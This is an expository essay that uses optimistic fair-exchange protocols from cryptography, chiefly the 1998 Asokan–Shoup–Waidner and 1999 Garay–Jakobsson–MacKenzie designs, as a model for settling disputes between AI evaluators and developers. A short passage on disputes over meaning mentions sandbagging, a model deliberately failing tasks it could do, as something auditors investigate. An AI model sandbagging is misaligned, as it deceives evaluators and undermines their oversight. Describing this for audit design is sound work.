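# Optimistic fair exchange with an offline third party as a model for settling AI evaluation disputes

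## What fair exchange is and how evaluation disputes resemble it

Fair exchange is a problem in cryptography and electronic commerce. Two parties who don't trust each other each hold a digital item that the other wants, and they need a way to swap so that either both get the promised item or neither does. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1998) gives a protocol, or set of rules about who sends which message when, for exchanging an electronic check for an airline ticket. The protocol includes a third party that both sides trust, but the third party does nothing unless one side cheats or crashes. Cryptographers call this kind of protocol optimistic.

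Outside evaluations of AI models also involve two parties that each keep secrets. The developer keeps the model's code and weights (the learned numbers that make it work) secret. The evaluator keeps its questions and methods secret, because a developer who has seen the questions can train the model on them. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), many developers of the most capable models already build third-party evaluations into their release process. When the two sides disagree about a result, someone has to settle the dispute, and if they are in different countries it isn't obvious who. An international adjudicator could in principle work like the third party in an optimistic protocol, staying out of ordinary tests and not routinely seeing the weights or the questions. How well that would work depends on how much of an evaluation dispute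 is an exchange problem.

### A score report for a statement about the model

Suppose a test run has just ended, and the evaluator has a signed score report while the developer has a signed statement that the tested model is the one it has deployed to customers. The evaluator wants the statement because, without it, the public can't know whether the scores apply to the product people use. The developer wants the report, perhaps to show to a regulator, and can't get it anywhere else.

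If the evaluator sends its report first, the developer can read the scores before deciding whether to send its statement vouching for the model. If the scores are bad, it can withhold the statement and later say that the evaluator tested an early version that never shipped. If the developer sends its statement first, the evaluator can withhold the report or ask for something extra, such as more access next time, before releasing it. A server crash at the wrong moment also leaves one side with both documents, even if neither side is malicious.

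Sending both items at the same instant would help, but networks don't allow it. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain in *Fair Exchange* that any item consists of many bits, transmission takes time, and either side can break it off. The sender also can't get a digital item back, since the recipient may keep a copy. Ordinary commerce relies on courts to settle such problems. Schunter (2000) observes in *Optimistic Fair Exchange* that contracts can be hard to enforce across borders and that enforcement may cost more than the deal is worth. This seems at least as true when an evaluator and a developer are in different countries.

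### Why the two cannot manage it alone

Even and Yacobi argued in 1980 that no sequence of messages between the evaluator and the developer can remove the risk. In any protocol with a fixed number of messages, one message from the developer first gives the evaluator enough to produce the developer's signed statement, and one message from the evaluator first gives the developer enough to produce the score report. Because different parties send these two messages, one must come before the other, and whichever party has what it needs first can stop sending. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in a survey also titled *Fair Exchange*, add that Rabin reached the same conclusion independently, and that it holds even if the network always delivers messages on time.

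In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner proved a different result that is often cited alongside the 1980 argument. They assumed that parties may crash but need not be malicious, and that the network delivers every message eventually but with no time limit. A developer waiting for the report then cannot tell whether the evaluator is slow or has crashed. Pagnia and Gärtner showed that a fair exchange protocol in this setting would also solve consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on a value, which was already known to be unsolvable there if even one computer can crash. As Torabi Dashti and Mauw point out, neither result implies the other. The 1980 argument matters more for evaluations, since the main worry is a party that deliberately withholds its side of the exchange. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) later proved that, with malicious parties on a network with time limits, there is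 no solution without some participant that everyone can trust in advance.

The 1980 argument has a gap that cryptographers spent years exploring. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) restates the result as covering protocols in which a single transmission takes the receiver from having none of the signature to having all of it. Releasing the signature gradually avoids the result. In the paper's own protocol, the two sides trade secrets bit by bit, and if one quits, the other can compute the rest by brute force with about as much work as the quitter needs. This assumes roughly equal computing power, which is unlikely between a frontier AI developer and almost any evaluator. *A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Ben-Or, Goldreich, Micali and Rivest, 1990) does not need this assumption and keeps the chance of an unfair outcome close to zero, but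 not at zero.

Schunter estimates that such probabilistic protocols need about 100 rounds of messages for a 99 percent guarantee. Schunter also objects that someone who learns that their house has sold with probability 95 percent doesn't know whether they may offer it to another buyer. An evaluator whose statement is valid with probability 95 percent would have the same problem when deciding whether to publish.

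### What the third party sees, and how much it has to do

So the two sides have to trust a third party, but they can choose how much it does. In the simplest arrangement, an in-line third party handles every exchange. It receives documents from the evaluator and the developer, checks that each is what the other side asked for, and forwards them. This is fair and easy to understand, but one institution reads every score report and statement, and it has to be available whenever anyone wants to trade. Schunter calls this a bottleneck for trust as well as for performance, because the third party may be able to track who exchanges what with whom. In AI evaluation, it would also accumulate unpublished test results from competing companies, which would make it an attractive target for theft.

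An online third party also takes part in every exchange but handles less of it. Torabi Dashti and Mauw compare it to a lightweight notary. *Multi-Party Non-Repudiation*, by Onieva, Zhou and Lopez, describes one design in which the notary signs only the key to a message and makes the signed key available to both sides. In the example, the evaluator would send the encrypted report straight to the developer and give the notary the key. The notary would learn that the two were trading, and when, but would not receive the report. It does little work per exchange, but if it goes down, every exchange has to wait.

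An offline third party takes no part unless someone contacts it. If the evaluator and the developer both behave, it doesn't even learn that an exchange took place. If one of them complains, it sees the messages from that exchange, and it may see the documents if it has to complete the swap. Its load therefore depends on the number of complaints, not the number of evaluations. Asokan and colleagues add that a lighter load makes it cheaper to run several copies of the service, so that it doesn't become a single point of failure. However, Torabi Dashti and Mauw report that on a network with no time limits, the third party has to keep a record of disputed exchanges more or less forever. Otherwise it might tell the evaluator in March that the exchange is cancelled, then complete it for the developer in June.

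Torabi Dashti and Mauw cite a proof that exchange with an offline third party can't work unless that party can either produce a missing item from the sender's earlier promise or cancel an item that has already been sent. The developer's statement could meet both conditions. The developer can deposit it in encrypted form (the 1998 protocol shows how to do this for signatures), and a third party with the right authority could declare it void. The score report is harder to handle because nobody can cancel what the developer has learned by reading it. Pagnia and colleagues derive a rule from these properties that an item the third party can cancel should be sent before one it can produce on demand. By that rule, the statement should be sent before the report, provided that only the third party can void the statement.

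### The basic terms

*Fairness* still means that either both parties get the promised item or neither does. In the example, the developer ends up with the scores if and only if the evaluator ends up with the statement.

A fair exchange can still leave one party waiting indefinitely. Torabi Dashti and Mauw imagine a seller who signs a letter promising a property to the buyer as soon as the buyer countersigns, agreeing to pay. The deal is fair, since the buyer can't get the property without owing the money. But the buyer can countersign next week or in ten years, and until then the seller can't sell to anyone else. *Timeliness* prevents this by letting each party bring the exchange to a fair end through the third party, without the other's cooperation. An evaluator whose counterpart has stopped answering could then get either the statement or a binding cancellation.

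A party has an *advantage* if, at some moment, it alone can choose whether the exchange completes or is cancelled. *Abuse-freeness* requires only that no party can prove to an outsider that it has an advantage. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a job-seeker who has no intention of taking a job but shows the employer's signed contract to a second employer to get a higher salary. A developer could similarly take an evaluator's signed promise to a rival evaluator and ask for gentler terms. In an abuse-free protocol, the promise would convince only the developer.

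A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it, and that its maker can later open. Mitchell (2008), in *Contract-Signing Protocols*, builds one from a hash function, which turns data into a short string and makes it infeasible to find other data with the same string. The evaluator could hash its questions together with some random data before the run and give the developer the hash. If the developer later suspects that the questions changed after the scores came in, the evaluator can open the commitment to whoever is judging the dispute.

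An *enclave* is a hardware-isolated computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The developer could load its weights and the evaluator its questions into one enclave without either side seeing the other's. A pilot evaluation tried this idea in 2026. *Attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware about which software an enclave is running. The evaluator could use it to check that the scores came from the agreed test program and not an altered copy. Using hardware for part of the third party's job is an old idea, and Onieva and colleagues describe tamper-resistant smartcards in that role. Relying on hardware this way requires both sides to trust its maker.

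### Delivery, computation and meaning

One kind of evaluation dispute is a *delivery* dispute, in which someone says that a promised item never came. Onieva and colleagues list the usual forms: the sender claims to have sent a message and the recipient denies getting it, the recipient claims to have received a message that the supposed sender denies sending, or the two disagree about whether it arrived before a deadline. Good records can settle these disputes. According to their survey, each piece of evidence should include the identities of both parties, the message or a fingerprint of it, and the time.

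A *computation* dispute starts after both documents have arrived. Suppose the report credits the model with solving 40 of 100 tasks, but the developer insists that the agreed model solves 25 on the agreed questions. If the two sides fixed the model, the questions and the settings beforehand, someone can find the right answer by rerunning the test, at least up to the randomness in the model's outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, has auditors repeat a sample of a company's internal evaluations to verify that the company ran them as described. The developer's statement can also be wrong, if the deployed model is not the tested one. To check this, the proposal suggests that auditors develop statistical signatures of models, which would let them confirm whether the model they audited corresponds to the one in use.

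In disputes over *meaning*, both sides accept the number but disagree about what it shows. The questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have failed tasks it could have done, which AI researchers call sandbagging and which *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors investigate. Or the test may be fine but not support the evaluator's conclusion that the model is safe to release. Running the same test again doesn't help, because it will probably produce the same number.

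Fair exchange deals with delivery, as the setup by Pagnia and colleagues shows. Each party starts with an item and a description of the item it wants in return, and a procedure checks whether the item offered matches the description. All of the protocol's guarantees are relative to that description. A digital signature is easy to check, but a promise of "high performance" in software is not, because nobody can state it precisely enough. They also imagine a buyer who wants a text on some subject and checks it for a list of keywords. A seller who knows the list can string the words together into nonsense, and the exchange is still formally fair.

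A workable description of the score report might require the evaluator's signature, the hashes of the model and the questions, and one score per task. A server can quickly check that a report meets these requirements, but not that the scores are right. A valid signature on the developer's statement doesn't make the statement true either. The exchange could be perfectly fair even if the report is wrong and the statement is a lie. Each party would still hold a document that the other can't plausibly deny having signed, which is useful evidence if they then dispute the computation.

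Designers of exchange protocols saw early on that checking the goods is a separate job from exchanging them. Asokan and colleagues mention Franklin and Reiter's suggestion that an independent authority certify the quality of the exchanged data. Pagnia and colleagues note that one trusted server could handle the exchange and another the validation. An adjudicator of evaluation disputes could divide its work the same way. A small service with very little access could handle delivery complaints, while a separate body, which would need expertise and far more access, could handle arguments about what the scores are and what they mean.

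## The 1998 Asokan–Shoup–Waidner protocol: a third party that acts only on request

A service that handles only delivery complaints still needs a rule about how late a complaint can be filed. The first detailed optimistic protocols used a deadline. Schunter describes one that Asokan, Schunter and Waidner published in 1997 for exchanging a message for a receipt. It fits the example if the developer's statement replaces the receipt. The evaluator signs a hash of its report, the developer signs a promise to accept that report, the evaluator sends the report, and the developer sends the statement. If the statement doesn't arrive in time, the evaluator takes the signed hash, the signed promise and the report to the third party, which forwards the report to the developer and signs a replacement for the statement.

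### Why a shared deadline fails

In the 1997 design, only the evaluator, which takes the risk of sending first, can call the third party. The developer therefore can't know how the exchange will end until the evaluator complains or the time limit passes. As Asokan explains in the doctoral thesis *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (1998), it is hard to find a time limit that suits both sides.

Suppose the evaluator has one hour to complain to the third party. If the developer takes the report and stops answering, and the evaluator's connection then goes down for ninety minutes, the third party will no longer accept the complaint when the evaluator reconnects. A thirty-day limit would protect the evaluator, but if the report never arrives, the developer may have to wait a month to find out whether its promise has become a binding statement. Asokan adds that a developer whose systems crash during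 the wait may be unable to prove later that it behaved correctly.

The same problem arises with cryptocurrencies. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) examines a scheme in which Alice's payment returns to her unless Bob publishes a signature within a fixed window. An attacker can flood Bob's connection so that his signature reaches the network but his transaction isn't confirmed before the window closes. Alice then has the signature and can take her money back.

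The 1998 protocol by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner has no shared deadline. Each side decides how long to wait for the next message and can then ask the third party for a final answer. An evaluator that stops waiting too early may cancel an exchange that would have worked, or involve the third party unnecessarily, but it can't lose its report without getting the other side's item in return.

The protocol also changes what a wronged party receives. In some earlier designs, the third party could only attest in an affidavit that the other side owed something. Asokan and colleagues let the third party recover the missing signature in its ordinary format, so the bank or airline that later accepts the signature doesn't need to know about the exchange protocol. This could matter a good deal to an evaluator, because a regulator in another country can check the developer's signature but may not recognise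 an affidavit from a foreign third party.

### Documents as promised secrets

The protocol reduces each signature to a secret number. The signer encrypts this number for the third party, who can use it to recover the signature if it is missing.

The reduction is easiest to see with a plain RSA signature, which is a number that gives the hash of the message when raised to a fixed power modulo a large public number. Anyone can raise the signature to this power, but only the holder of the private key can compute the signature from the hash. The hash is the *public value*, and the signature is the secret.

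Other kinds of signature take a little more work. A Schnorr signature, for example, consists of two numbers, c and z. The signer hands over c and the public value g^z, where g is a fixed public number and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The recipient can check that these fit the message and the signer's public key, and so knows that z would complete a valid signature. Getting z from g^z means computing a discrete logarithm, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Asokan and colleagues require that, in any such reduction, a successful check guarantees that the promised secret completes the signature, and that the public part does not make the signature easier to compute.

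This works directly for the developer's statement, because the two sides can agree on its text beforehand. It does not work for the score report, because agreeing on the text would reveal the scores to the developer. But the protocol can also exchange data encrypted under a key that the sender derives from a secret number of the same kind. The evaluator can therefore encrypt its signed report, hand over the ciphertext, and promise the key.

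The developer can check that the key it gets is the promised one, but it can't check in advance that the ciphertext holds a score report rather than random bytes. The 1998 protocol doesn't include a signed note from the evaluator identifying the ciphertext and describing its contents, but adding one would help. A developer who found junk inside could then show the note and the key to anyone as evidence.

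### Encrypting a secret so that the other side can check it

If the evaluator simply encrypted its secret for the third party, the developer could not tell the ciphertext from noise until it complained to the third party, and by then it might be too late. *Verifiable encryption* adds a proof that the ciphertext contains the promised secret, without revealing it. Asokan and colleagues build the proof by cut-and-choose, in which the recipient opens a random selection of the sender's ciphertexts and keeps the rest.

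The evaluator and the developer run the following round N times in parallel. The evaluator picks a random number, the mask, and encrypts it under the third party's public key. It sends the developer a hash that fixes both the ciphertext and the mask's public value, g^mask. The developer then tosses a coin. On heads, the evaluator reveals the random seed used to generate the round, and the developer recomputes the ciphertext to check that it was formed correctly. On tails, the evaluator sends the ciphertext without the seed, along with the sum of the mask and its secret. The developer can check the sum because g^(mask + secret) equals g^mask times g^secret, and it already has g^secret, the secret's public value. Since the mask is random, the sum alone reveals nothing about the secret.

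If the third party later decrypts one of the unopened ciphertexts, the developer subtracts the mask from the sum and has the secret.

An evaluator that wants to pass the check and still leave the developer with nothing must spoil the ciphertext in every tails round, because a single good one is enough to recover the secret. It must also be honest in every heads round, because the developer opens those. Since it has to commit before the coin tosses, it must guess all N correctly, which happens with a probability of about 2^-N. Asokan and colleagues consider N = 40 sufficient for most uses, which gives a cheater roughly one chance in a trillion.

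The proof also requires little data. The paper estimates about 4 KB when the secret is a discrete logarithm and about 7 KB for RSA, using the 1024-bit keys of the time. Longer modern keys would raise these figures. The evaluator could avoid the back-and-forth by deriving the coin tosses from a hash, but a cheater could then keep trying in private until the tosses let a false proof pass, so the paper recommends a much larger N, such as 80.

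Each ciphertext also carries a label that nobody can change afterwards, and the third party decrypts only if the complaint matches the label. The protocol's fairness depends heavily on this label, because the evaluator uses it to specify in advance what the developer must hand over in return. According to Asokan, an earlier scheme by Stadler allowed publicly verifiable encryption but offered no easy way to attach such information.

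Later work extends the proof to the data itself. In *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025), before the server releases the key, it proves that its ciphertexts encrypt data matching an earlier commitment. If the evaluator committed to its report as soon as the test ended, a proof of this kind could show the developer that the encrypted report was the one the evaluator had committed to.

Asokan's thesis also describes a more efficient variant that requires some preparation. The evaluator first deposits a batch of random masks with the third party and gets a certificate for each. In a later exchange, it uses one of these masks and shows the certificate, which replaces the coin tosses. The third party still never sees the secret. This variant might suit an evaluator that tests models every month, although the third party would then know who its customers are.

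### The seven steps

Asokan and colleagues call the party that moves first A and the other B. Here, the evaluator is A and the developer is B.

1. The evaluator sends the encrypted report and the public value of its secret, which is the key to the report.
2. The developer checks that the public value has the right form. It sends the public value of its own secret, with the data that shows that this secret would complete its signature on the agreed statement.
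3. The evaluator checks this. It then picks a random number r and computes v = f(r), where f is a one-way function, so that nobody can work back from v to r. It gives the developer a verifiable encryption of its secret, labelled with v and with the developer's public value.
4. The developer checks the proof and stops if it fails. Otherwise it gives the evaluator a verifiable encryption of its own secret, labelled with v.
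5. The evaluator checks that proof. If it fails, or never arrives, the evaluator asks the third party to abort. Otherwise it sends its secret to the developer.
6. The developer compares the secret with the public value from step 1. If the secret is wrong or missing, the developer makes the request called B-resolve. Otherwise it opens the report and sends its own secret.
7. The evaluator compares that secret with the public value from step 2. If it is wrong or missing, the evaluator makes the request called A-resolve. Otherwise it completes the developer's signature.

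The two sides exchange nothing of value before step 5. By then each side holds an encrypted secret that the third party can open but the holder can't, and v serves as a case number for the exchange.

### What a complaint has to contain

The third party keeps records, each under a case number. An *abort* record means it has cancelled the exchange. A *deposit* record means the developer has come to collect and left its own secret with the third party. A *no-abort* record means the evaluator has collected and can no longer cancel.

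When the evaluator asks to abort, the third party first looks for a matching deposit. If it finds one, it sends the evaluator the developer's secret instead of cancelling. If it finds a no-abort record, it replies that an abort is not allowed. If it finds neither, it writes an abort record and confirms the cancellation.

B-resolve and A-resolve requests both fail if there is an abort record. Otherwise, for a B-resolve request, the third party writes a deposit record containing the developer's secret, decrypts the evaluator's masks and sends them to the developer. For an A-resolve request, it writes a no-abort record, decrypts the developer's masks and sends them to the evaluator.

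| Request | What the complainant submits | What the third party checks | What the third party learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort (evaluator) | r; the developer's public value and a description of its mathematical setting | Its deposit and no-abort records for f(r); for a deposit, also the public value | The case number, the public value, and that someone wants to cancel |
| B-resolve (developer) | The evaluator's encrypted secret; v; the developer's own secret and the description | Its abort records for v; whether the label matches v and the public value of the submitted secret | The developer's secret, and the evaluator's random masks |
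| A-resolve (evaluator) | The developer's encrypted secret; r | Its abort records for f(r); whether the label matches f(r) | The case number, and the developer's random masks |

A complainant doesn't have to prove that the other side misbehaved, and the third party doesn't ask who was at fault. It also doesn't need to know who is complaining, because Asokan and colleagues don't assume that requests are authenticated. The complaint contains no weights, test questions or scores, and even the encrypted report stays with the developer.

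But the complainant must have kept its own files. A developer that loses the evaluator's encrypted secret in a crash, or the sums that go with the masks, can no longer recover the report, so both sides should save everything to durable storage before taking the next step. They should also encrypt their requests to the third party. Asokan points out that if the evaluator could read the developer's B-resolve request in transit, it would have the developer's secret and could then abort. If the developer could read an A-resolve request, it could copy r and use it to cancel an exchange from which it had already benefited.

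The developer's secret also needs care. For a plain RSA signature, the secret is the finished signature, so after a B-resolve request the third party holds a valid signature on the statement. That seems harmless if the developer meant to publish the statement anyway. But if the roles were reversed, an evaluator that complained would leave the key to its score report with the third party. Asokan and colleagues remark that the parties can use standard techniques to *blind* both secrets, disguising them with random values so that the third party learns nothing useful if both sides are honest. An adjudicator that promised not to see results would probably want blinding in any case, and giving the evaluator the part of A limits the damage if someone implements the blinding badly.

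*Automatic Teller Machines for Offline E-cash* (2026) also tries to limit what the evidence reveals. The user gives the machine a signed receipt for the withdrawal, which contains nothing that identifies the coin, and the machine then opens its commitment to the coin. The bank steps in only if a dispute arises during the exchange.

### Three runs of the example

If both sides are honest and the network works, the third party receives and stores nothing. The evaluator sends the key in step 5, the developer opens the report and returns its secret in step 6, and the evaluator completes the signed statement in step 7.

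Suppose the evaluator goes silent after step 4, when it has received the developer's encrypted secret. Its server may be down, or it may be delaying on purpose. Meanwhile it can choose between cancelling and completing the exchange, which is an advantage in the sense defined earlier, and the protocol is not abuse-free. The developer can end the uncertainty at any time with a B-resolve request. If the evaluator hasn't already aborted, the third party stores the developer's secret and sends back the masks, which the developer uses to open the report. When the evaluator returns, it can still get the statement. An A-resolve request works because there is no abort record, and an abort request returns the developer's stored secret. If the evaluator had aborted before going silent, neither party would get anything.

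The deposit matters if the developer skips step 4, though it looks redundant in this run, where the evaluator holds an encrypted secret that the third party could open. After receiving the evaluator's encrypted secret in step 3, the developer could go straight to the third party. The evaluator would then have nothing to resolve with and could only abort. It would get the statement only because the third party had required the developer to deposit its secret first. Depositing a false secret wouldn't help the developer, because its public value wouldn't match the label and the third party would refuse to decrypt. The false deposit also wouldn't block the evaluator's abort request, which names the true public value.

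In the third run the evaluator tries to cheat. After step 4 it asks the third party to abort, and the third party finds no earlier record and cancels the exchange. The evaluator then sends an A-resolve request with the developer's encrypted secret, hoping to get the statement while the developer remains locked out. The third party finds the abort record and refuses. The evaluator can't get around this by starting again with a different r, because the label on the developer's encrypted secret contains the original v. If the evaluator resolves first instead, it gets the statement, but the no-abort record prevents it from cancelling later, and the developer can still collect the key.

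All of this depends on the developer being unable to abort. The third party accepts an abort request only from someone who knows r, and only the evaluator knows r before a complaint is made. If the developer could also abort, it could take the key in step 5 and then cancel the exchange, and the evaluator's A-resolve request would fail because the exchange was already recorded as aborted. The developer doesn't need the right to abort, since it can walk away before step 4 without losing anything and can resolve after that. Asokan considers giving the responding party the right to abort in a shortened version of a related contract-signing protocol, and finds that the party who moves first then loses timeliness.

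The paper's fairness proof generalises these cases. The attacker in the proof plays one of the parties, controls the whole network, and can delay the honest party's requests to the third party, though not forever. If the honest party is the evaluator, it is practically certain to get the statement once it has accepted the developer's encrypted secret or the developer has made a valid deposit. Before then, the attacker has seen only public values and proofs that it could have simulated without knowing the evaluator's secret. To get the evaluator's item without giving up its own, the attacker would therefore have to break the underlying cryptography. The proof relies on the usual idealisation that hash functions behave like black boxes with random outputs.

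### What the third party must do, and how fast

The proof assumes that the third party is honest, follows the rules above and keeps its keys safe. A third party that aborts the exchange for one side and resolves it for the other can destroy fairness. The third party must also handle one request at a time. If an adjudicator had offices in Geneva and Singapore that didn't compare records before answering, one could confirm the evaluator's abort while the other gave the developer the key.

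The third party also has to keep its records, though in practice not forever. Asokan and colleagues allow old records to expire, and Asokan suggests that a third party could advertise a lifetime of several years. Nobody has to wait that long, because a party can still end its exchange as early as it likes. Liu and colleagues move the records to a blockchain, so the third party stores nothing about past cases. However, the program that keeps these records also stores B's item after a B-resolve request, and on a public blockchain everyone can read it. This may be fine if the item is a statement that the developer would publish anyway, but not if it is the key to a confidential report.

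Finally, each party must be able to reach the third party eventually. Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain that this assumption is hard to avoid because an attacker who could block every message forever could keep a party from ever learning how its exchange ended. They consider such an attacker unrealistic, since people who can't get through by computer can use the post, which is much slower but reliable and well protected by law. An evaluator whose country blocked its internet traffic could presumably send its complaint by courier.

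Given these assumptions, the protocol is timely. The developer can quit before it has promised anything. The evaluator can abort while it is waiting for the developer's promise, and after that stage either side can resolve. Liu and colleagues call this *strong timeliness* because an honest party can finish whenever it chooses. In a protocol with a fixed deadline, an honest party may know when the exchange will end but can't end it sooner.

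Neither version specifies a response time in days. In the formal model, replies from the third party arrive within a "finite, but unbounded" time, which could be an hour or a year. The 1998 paper and Asokan's thesis from the same year draw somewhat different conclusions from this. According to the paper, time-outs in earlier protocols could cause real losses when the item is a stock quote, for example, but its own protocol avoids this as long as the third party is available. In the thesis, Asokan calls the optimistic approach inappropriate for time-sensitive items such as current stock quotes, because an attacker may delay a request until the item has lost its value.

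The thesis seems closer to an evaluator's situation. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday, and the evaluator wants to publish its scores before then with the developer's statement attached. The developer goes silent on Wednesday, and the evaluator's A-resolve request does not get through until the following Tuesday. The evaluator receives a valid statement, and the exchange is fair and timely by every definition in the paper, but the model has been on the market for four days. An adjudicator could promise to answer within one working day and keep several independent channels open for complaints, but the proof would not cover that institutional commitment.

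## The 1999 Garay–Jakobsson–MacKenzie protocol: promises that cannot be shown to outsiders

A party that already holds the other side's promise may delay finishing the exchange and use the promise elsewhere, as when a job-seeker shows one employer's signed contract to another. *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing* (Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie, 1999) introduced the term *abuse-free* for protocols that prevent this, and presented one.

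Suppose the evaluator is a government institute, the developer is a company in a rival country, and they have negotiated a settlement after a bad test result. The developer will admit in writing that its model helped testers take over a simulated power grid, and the evaluator's government will let the model back into its market once the developer has fixed the problem. Unlike a score report, this text contains nothing new to either side, so both can agree on it beforehand and sign it. The evaluator starts the exchange, and the developer replies with a promise to sign. The evaluator then shows this promise to a newspaper, or to allied governments that are undecided about banning the company's products, and cancels the exchange.

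Neither side has a signed contract, so the outcome is fair by the usual definition, but the developer has made its admission and received no market access in return.

### What an outsider can check

The form of the developer's promise determines how much the evaluator can prove to its allies. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner also published a lighter protocol for signing contracts, in which each side signs the text together with the hash of a secret number and later reveals the number to complete the contract. The developer's promise in that protocol carries an ordinary signature, so anyone with the developer's public key can check it.

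*A Dolev-Yao-based Definition of Abuse-free Protocols* (Kähler, Küsters and Wilke, 2006) proved that a dishonest party can abuse this lighter protocol. It defines "convincing" an outsider by a test that the outsider runs on a message. The cheater can produce a message that passes only if the cheater has at some point been able to choose the outcome. The cheater decides which messages to show and when, so the outsider never knows whether the evidence is current. For example, an ally who sees the developer's promise on Thursday can't tell whether the evaluator cancelled the exchange on Tuesday. This uncertainty hardly matters if the evaluator only wants to embarrass the developer.

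The 1998 protocol with verifiable encryption is harder to abuse. Garay and colleagues credit it with resisting an *off-line* attack, in which the outsider receives a single message from the cheater. It resists this attack because a record of its cut-and-choose proof is worthless as evidence. An evaluator that picks the coin tosses in advance can fabricate a perfect-looking record of the whole proof without the developer's help.

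In an *on-line* attack, the outsider and the cheater talk to each other during the exchange. The outsider could dictate the coin tosses over the phone, and so know that nobody had prepared the answers in advance. According to Garay and colleagues, every earlier contract-signing protocol was open to such attacks. Deriving the coin tosses from a hash, the shortcut mentioned earlier, would probably make the 1998 protocol more vulnerable, because anyone could then check the proof at any time. Küsters, Schnoor and Truderung confirmed in *A Formal Definition of Online Abuse-Freeness* (2010) that resisting an on-line attack is strictly harder than resisting an off-line one.

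### A promise with two possible authors

Garay and colleagues solve the problem with a *private contract signature*, which convinces only the recipient until the signer or the third party converts it into a signature that anyone can check.

To promise its signature on the settlement, the developer encrypts the number 1 under the third party's public key. Call the resulting ciphertext X. The developer sends X to the evaluator with a proof that one of these two statements is true:

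- X is an encryption of 1, and the sender can sign this text as the developer.
- X is an encryption of 2, and the sender can sign this text as the evaluator.

The proof doesn't reveal which of the two statements is true. But only someone with the evaluator's private key can make the second one true, and the evaluator knows it didn't write this message. If it has kept its key secret, X must contain 1 and the promise must come from the developer.

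An ally can't draw the same conclusion. The evaluator could have encrypted the number 2, used its own key, and produced a proof of the same form. To tell the two cases apart, the ally would need to know what X contains. Garay and colleagues show that, without the third party's key or the random number used in the encryption, this is as hard as the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, a standard problem in cryptography. The evaluator can't open X either, so it has no further evidence to give the ally. Listening in on the exchange doesn't help, because the evaluator can fabricate a promise on the spot and pretend it has just arrived.

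The encrypted number X lets the third party complete the settlement if the developer stops responding. Anyone who proves that X contains 1 rules out the second statement, which leaves the developer's signature on the settlement. The third party could not complete the settlement if the proof showed only that either the developer or the evaluator had signed.

The arithmetic is short. The third party has a private key x and a public key y = g^x, where g is a fixed public number. To encrypt 1, the developer picks a random number r and computes two values, a = y^r and b = g^r, which together make up X. (An encryption of 2 would have a = 2·y^r.) There are then two ways to prove that X contains 1:

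- The developer knows r, and can prove that a and b are the same power of y and g.
- The third party knows x, and can prove that a and y are the same power of b and g. This works because b^x = g^(rx) = y^r = a.

Neither proof reveals r or x, and neither is possible if X contains 2. As soon as the evaluator receives the promise, it can verify without contacting anyone that the third party will be able to convert the promise.

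The two proofs look different, so a reader of the finished contract can see who did the conversion. Garay and colleagues also give a version that hides this, for signers who fear bad publicity if people learn that a contract needed outside help. Showing who did the conversion makes the third party accountable, because a confirmed cancellation and a signature it converted for the same contract together show that it cheated.

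### Four messages

The evaluator is again A, the party that starts.

1. The evaluator sends its private contract signature on the settlement.
2. The developer checks it and replies with its own, or quits.
3. The evaluator converts its promise into a public signature and sends that. If no valid promise arrived in step 2, it asks the third party to abort instead.
4. The developer converts its promise and sends the result. If the evaluator's public signature never came, the developer asks the third party to resolve. The evaluator can do the same if step 4 fails.

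The abort and resolve rules closely follow those of the 1998 protocol. However, a party that wants to resolve must now deposit its own public signature, and the third party converts the other side's promise instead of decrypting a secret.

After step 2, the evaluator has a promise that it can't use to convince its allies. To get a signature that would convince them, it must send its own public signature to the developer or deposit it with the third party, and either way the developer can get a valid contract too. The evaluator can't get out of the contract by sending its signature in step 3 and then cancelling. If a party can show both public signatures, the contract stands, because the evaluator must have requested the cancellation after signing.

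The protocol lacks a few advantages of the 1998 design. A finished private contract signature has its own format, so a foreign regulator would need software that recognises it. The third party also learns more from a complaint, because it must check that both signatures cover the same text. The parties could presumably hide the wording from the third party by signing a hash of the settlement.

Cancelling can also give the developer evidence to show outsiders. The abort request carries the evaluator's ordinary signature on the text and both parties' names. If the developer later tries to resolve, the third party sends it a copy of the request, which the developer can show to anyone as proof that the evaluator had been negotiating these terms. The evaluator's copy proves nothing about the developer, because the third party confirms a cancellation without having seen anything from the developer.

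In exchange, the protocol needs less computation. Garay and colleagues count exponentiations (raising one large number to the power of another), which take up most of the computing time. Their protocol needs 32, however small the parties want the chance of successful cheating to be. The 1998 protocol needs 2k + 4, where k is the number of rounds, to reduce that chance to 2^-k, so it needs more than 32 once k exceeds 14. With the 40 rounds that Asokan and colleagues consider sufficient for most uses, it needs 84. The saving mattered in 1999, but two institutions that settle a few disputes a year would hardly notice it today, so they should choose between the protocols based on what outsiders can check.

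### What waiting gives away

The evaluator can't show the developer's promise to outsiders, but it can still delay acting on it. In 2003, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that this weakness is unavoidable for a large class of protocols. In any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a party that waits for its counterpart before contacting the third party gives the counterpart an advantage at some point.

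Chadha and colleagues' model has no clock, so they represent patience by letting the opponent decide when the patient party's timers run out. No real opponent has this power. The assumption is a technical device that limits the analysis to runs in which the patient party waits long enough.

The proof starts from a run in which both sides follow the protocol and the third party does nothing. The evaluator begins with no way to get the developer's signature without the developer's help and ends with the signature, so some move in between must be the first to give it some control over getting the signature. A party can first gain control only through something the other side does, so the developer must have made that move. In the 1999 protocol, it is message 2, the developer's promise.

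Because the protocol is timely, the evaluator must be able to end the exchange without the developer's cooperation just before it receives the developer's promise. It can't yet get the signature at that point, so it must be able to cancel. The third party doesn't learn of the promise when the developer sends it, so the evaluator can still cancel after receiving it. The evaluator can now also complete the exchange by following the protocol. While the developer waits, the evaluator alone decides whether the exchange is cancelled or completed.

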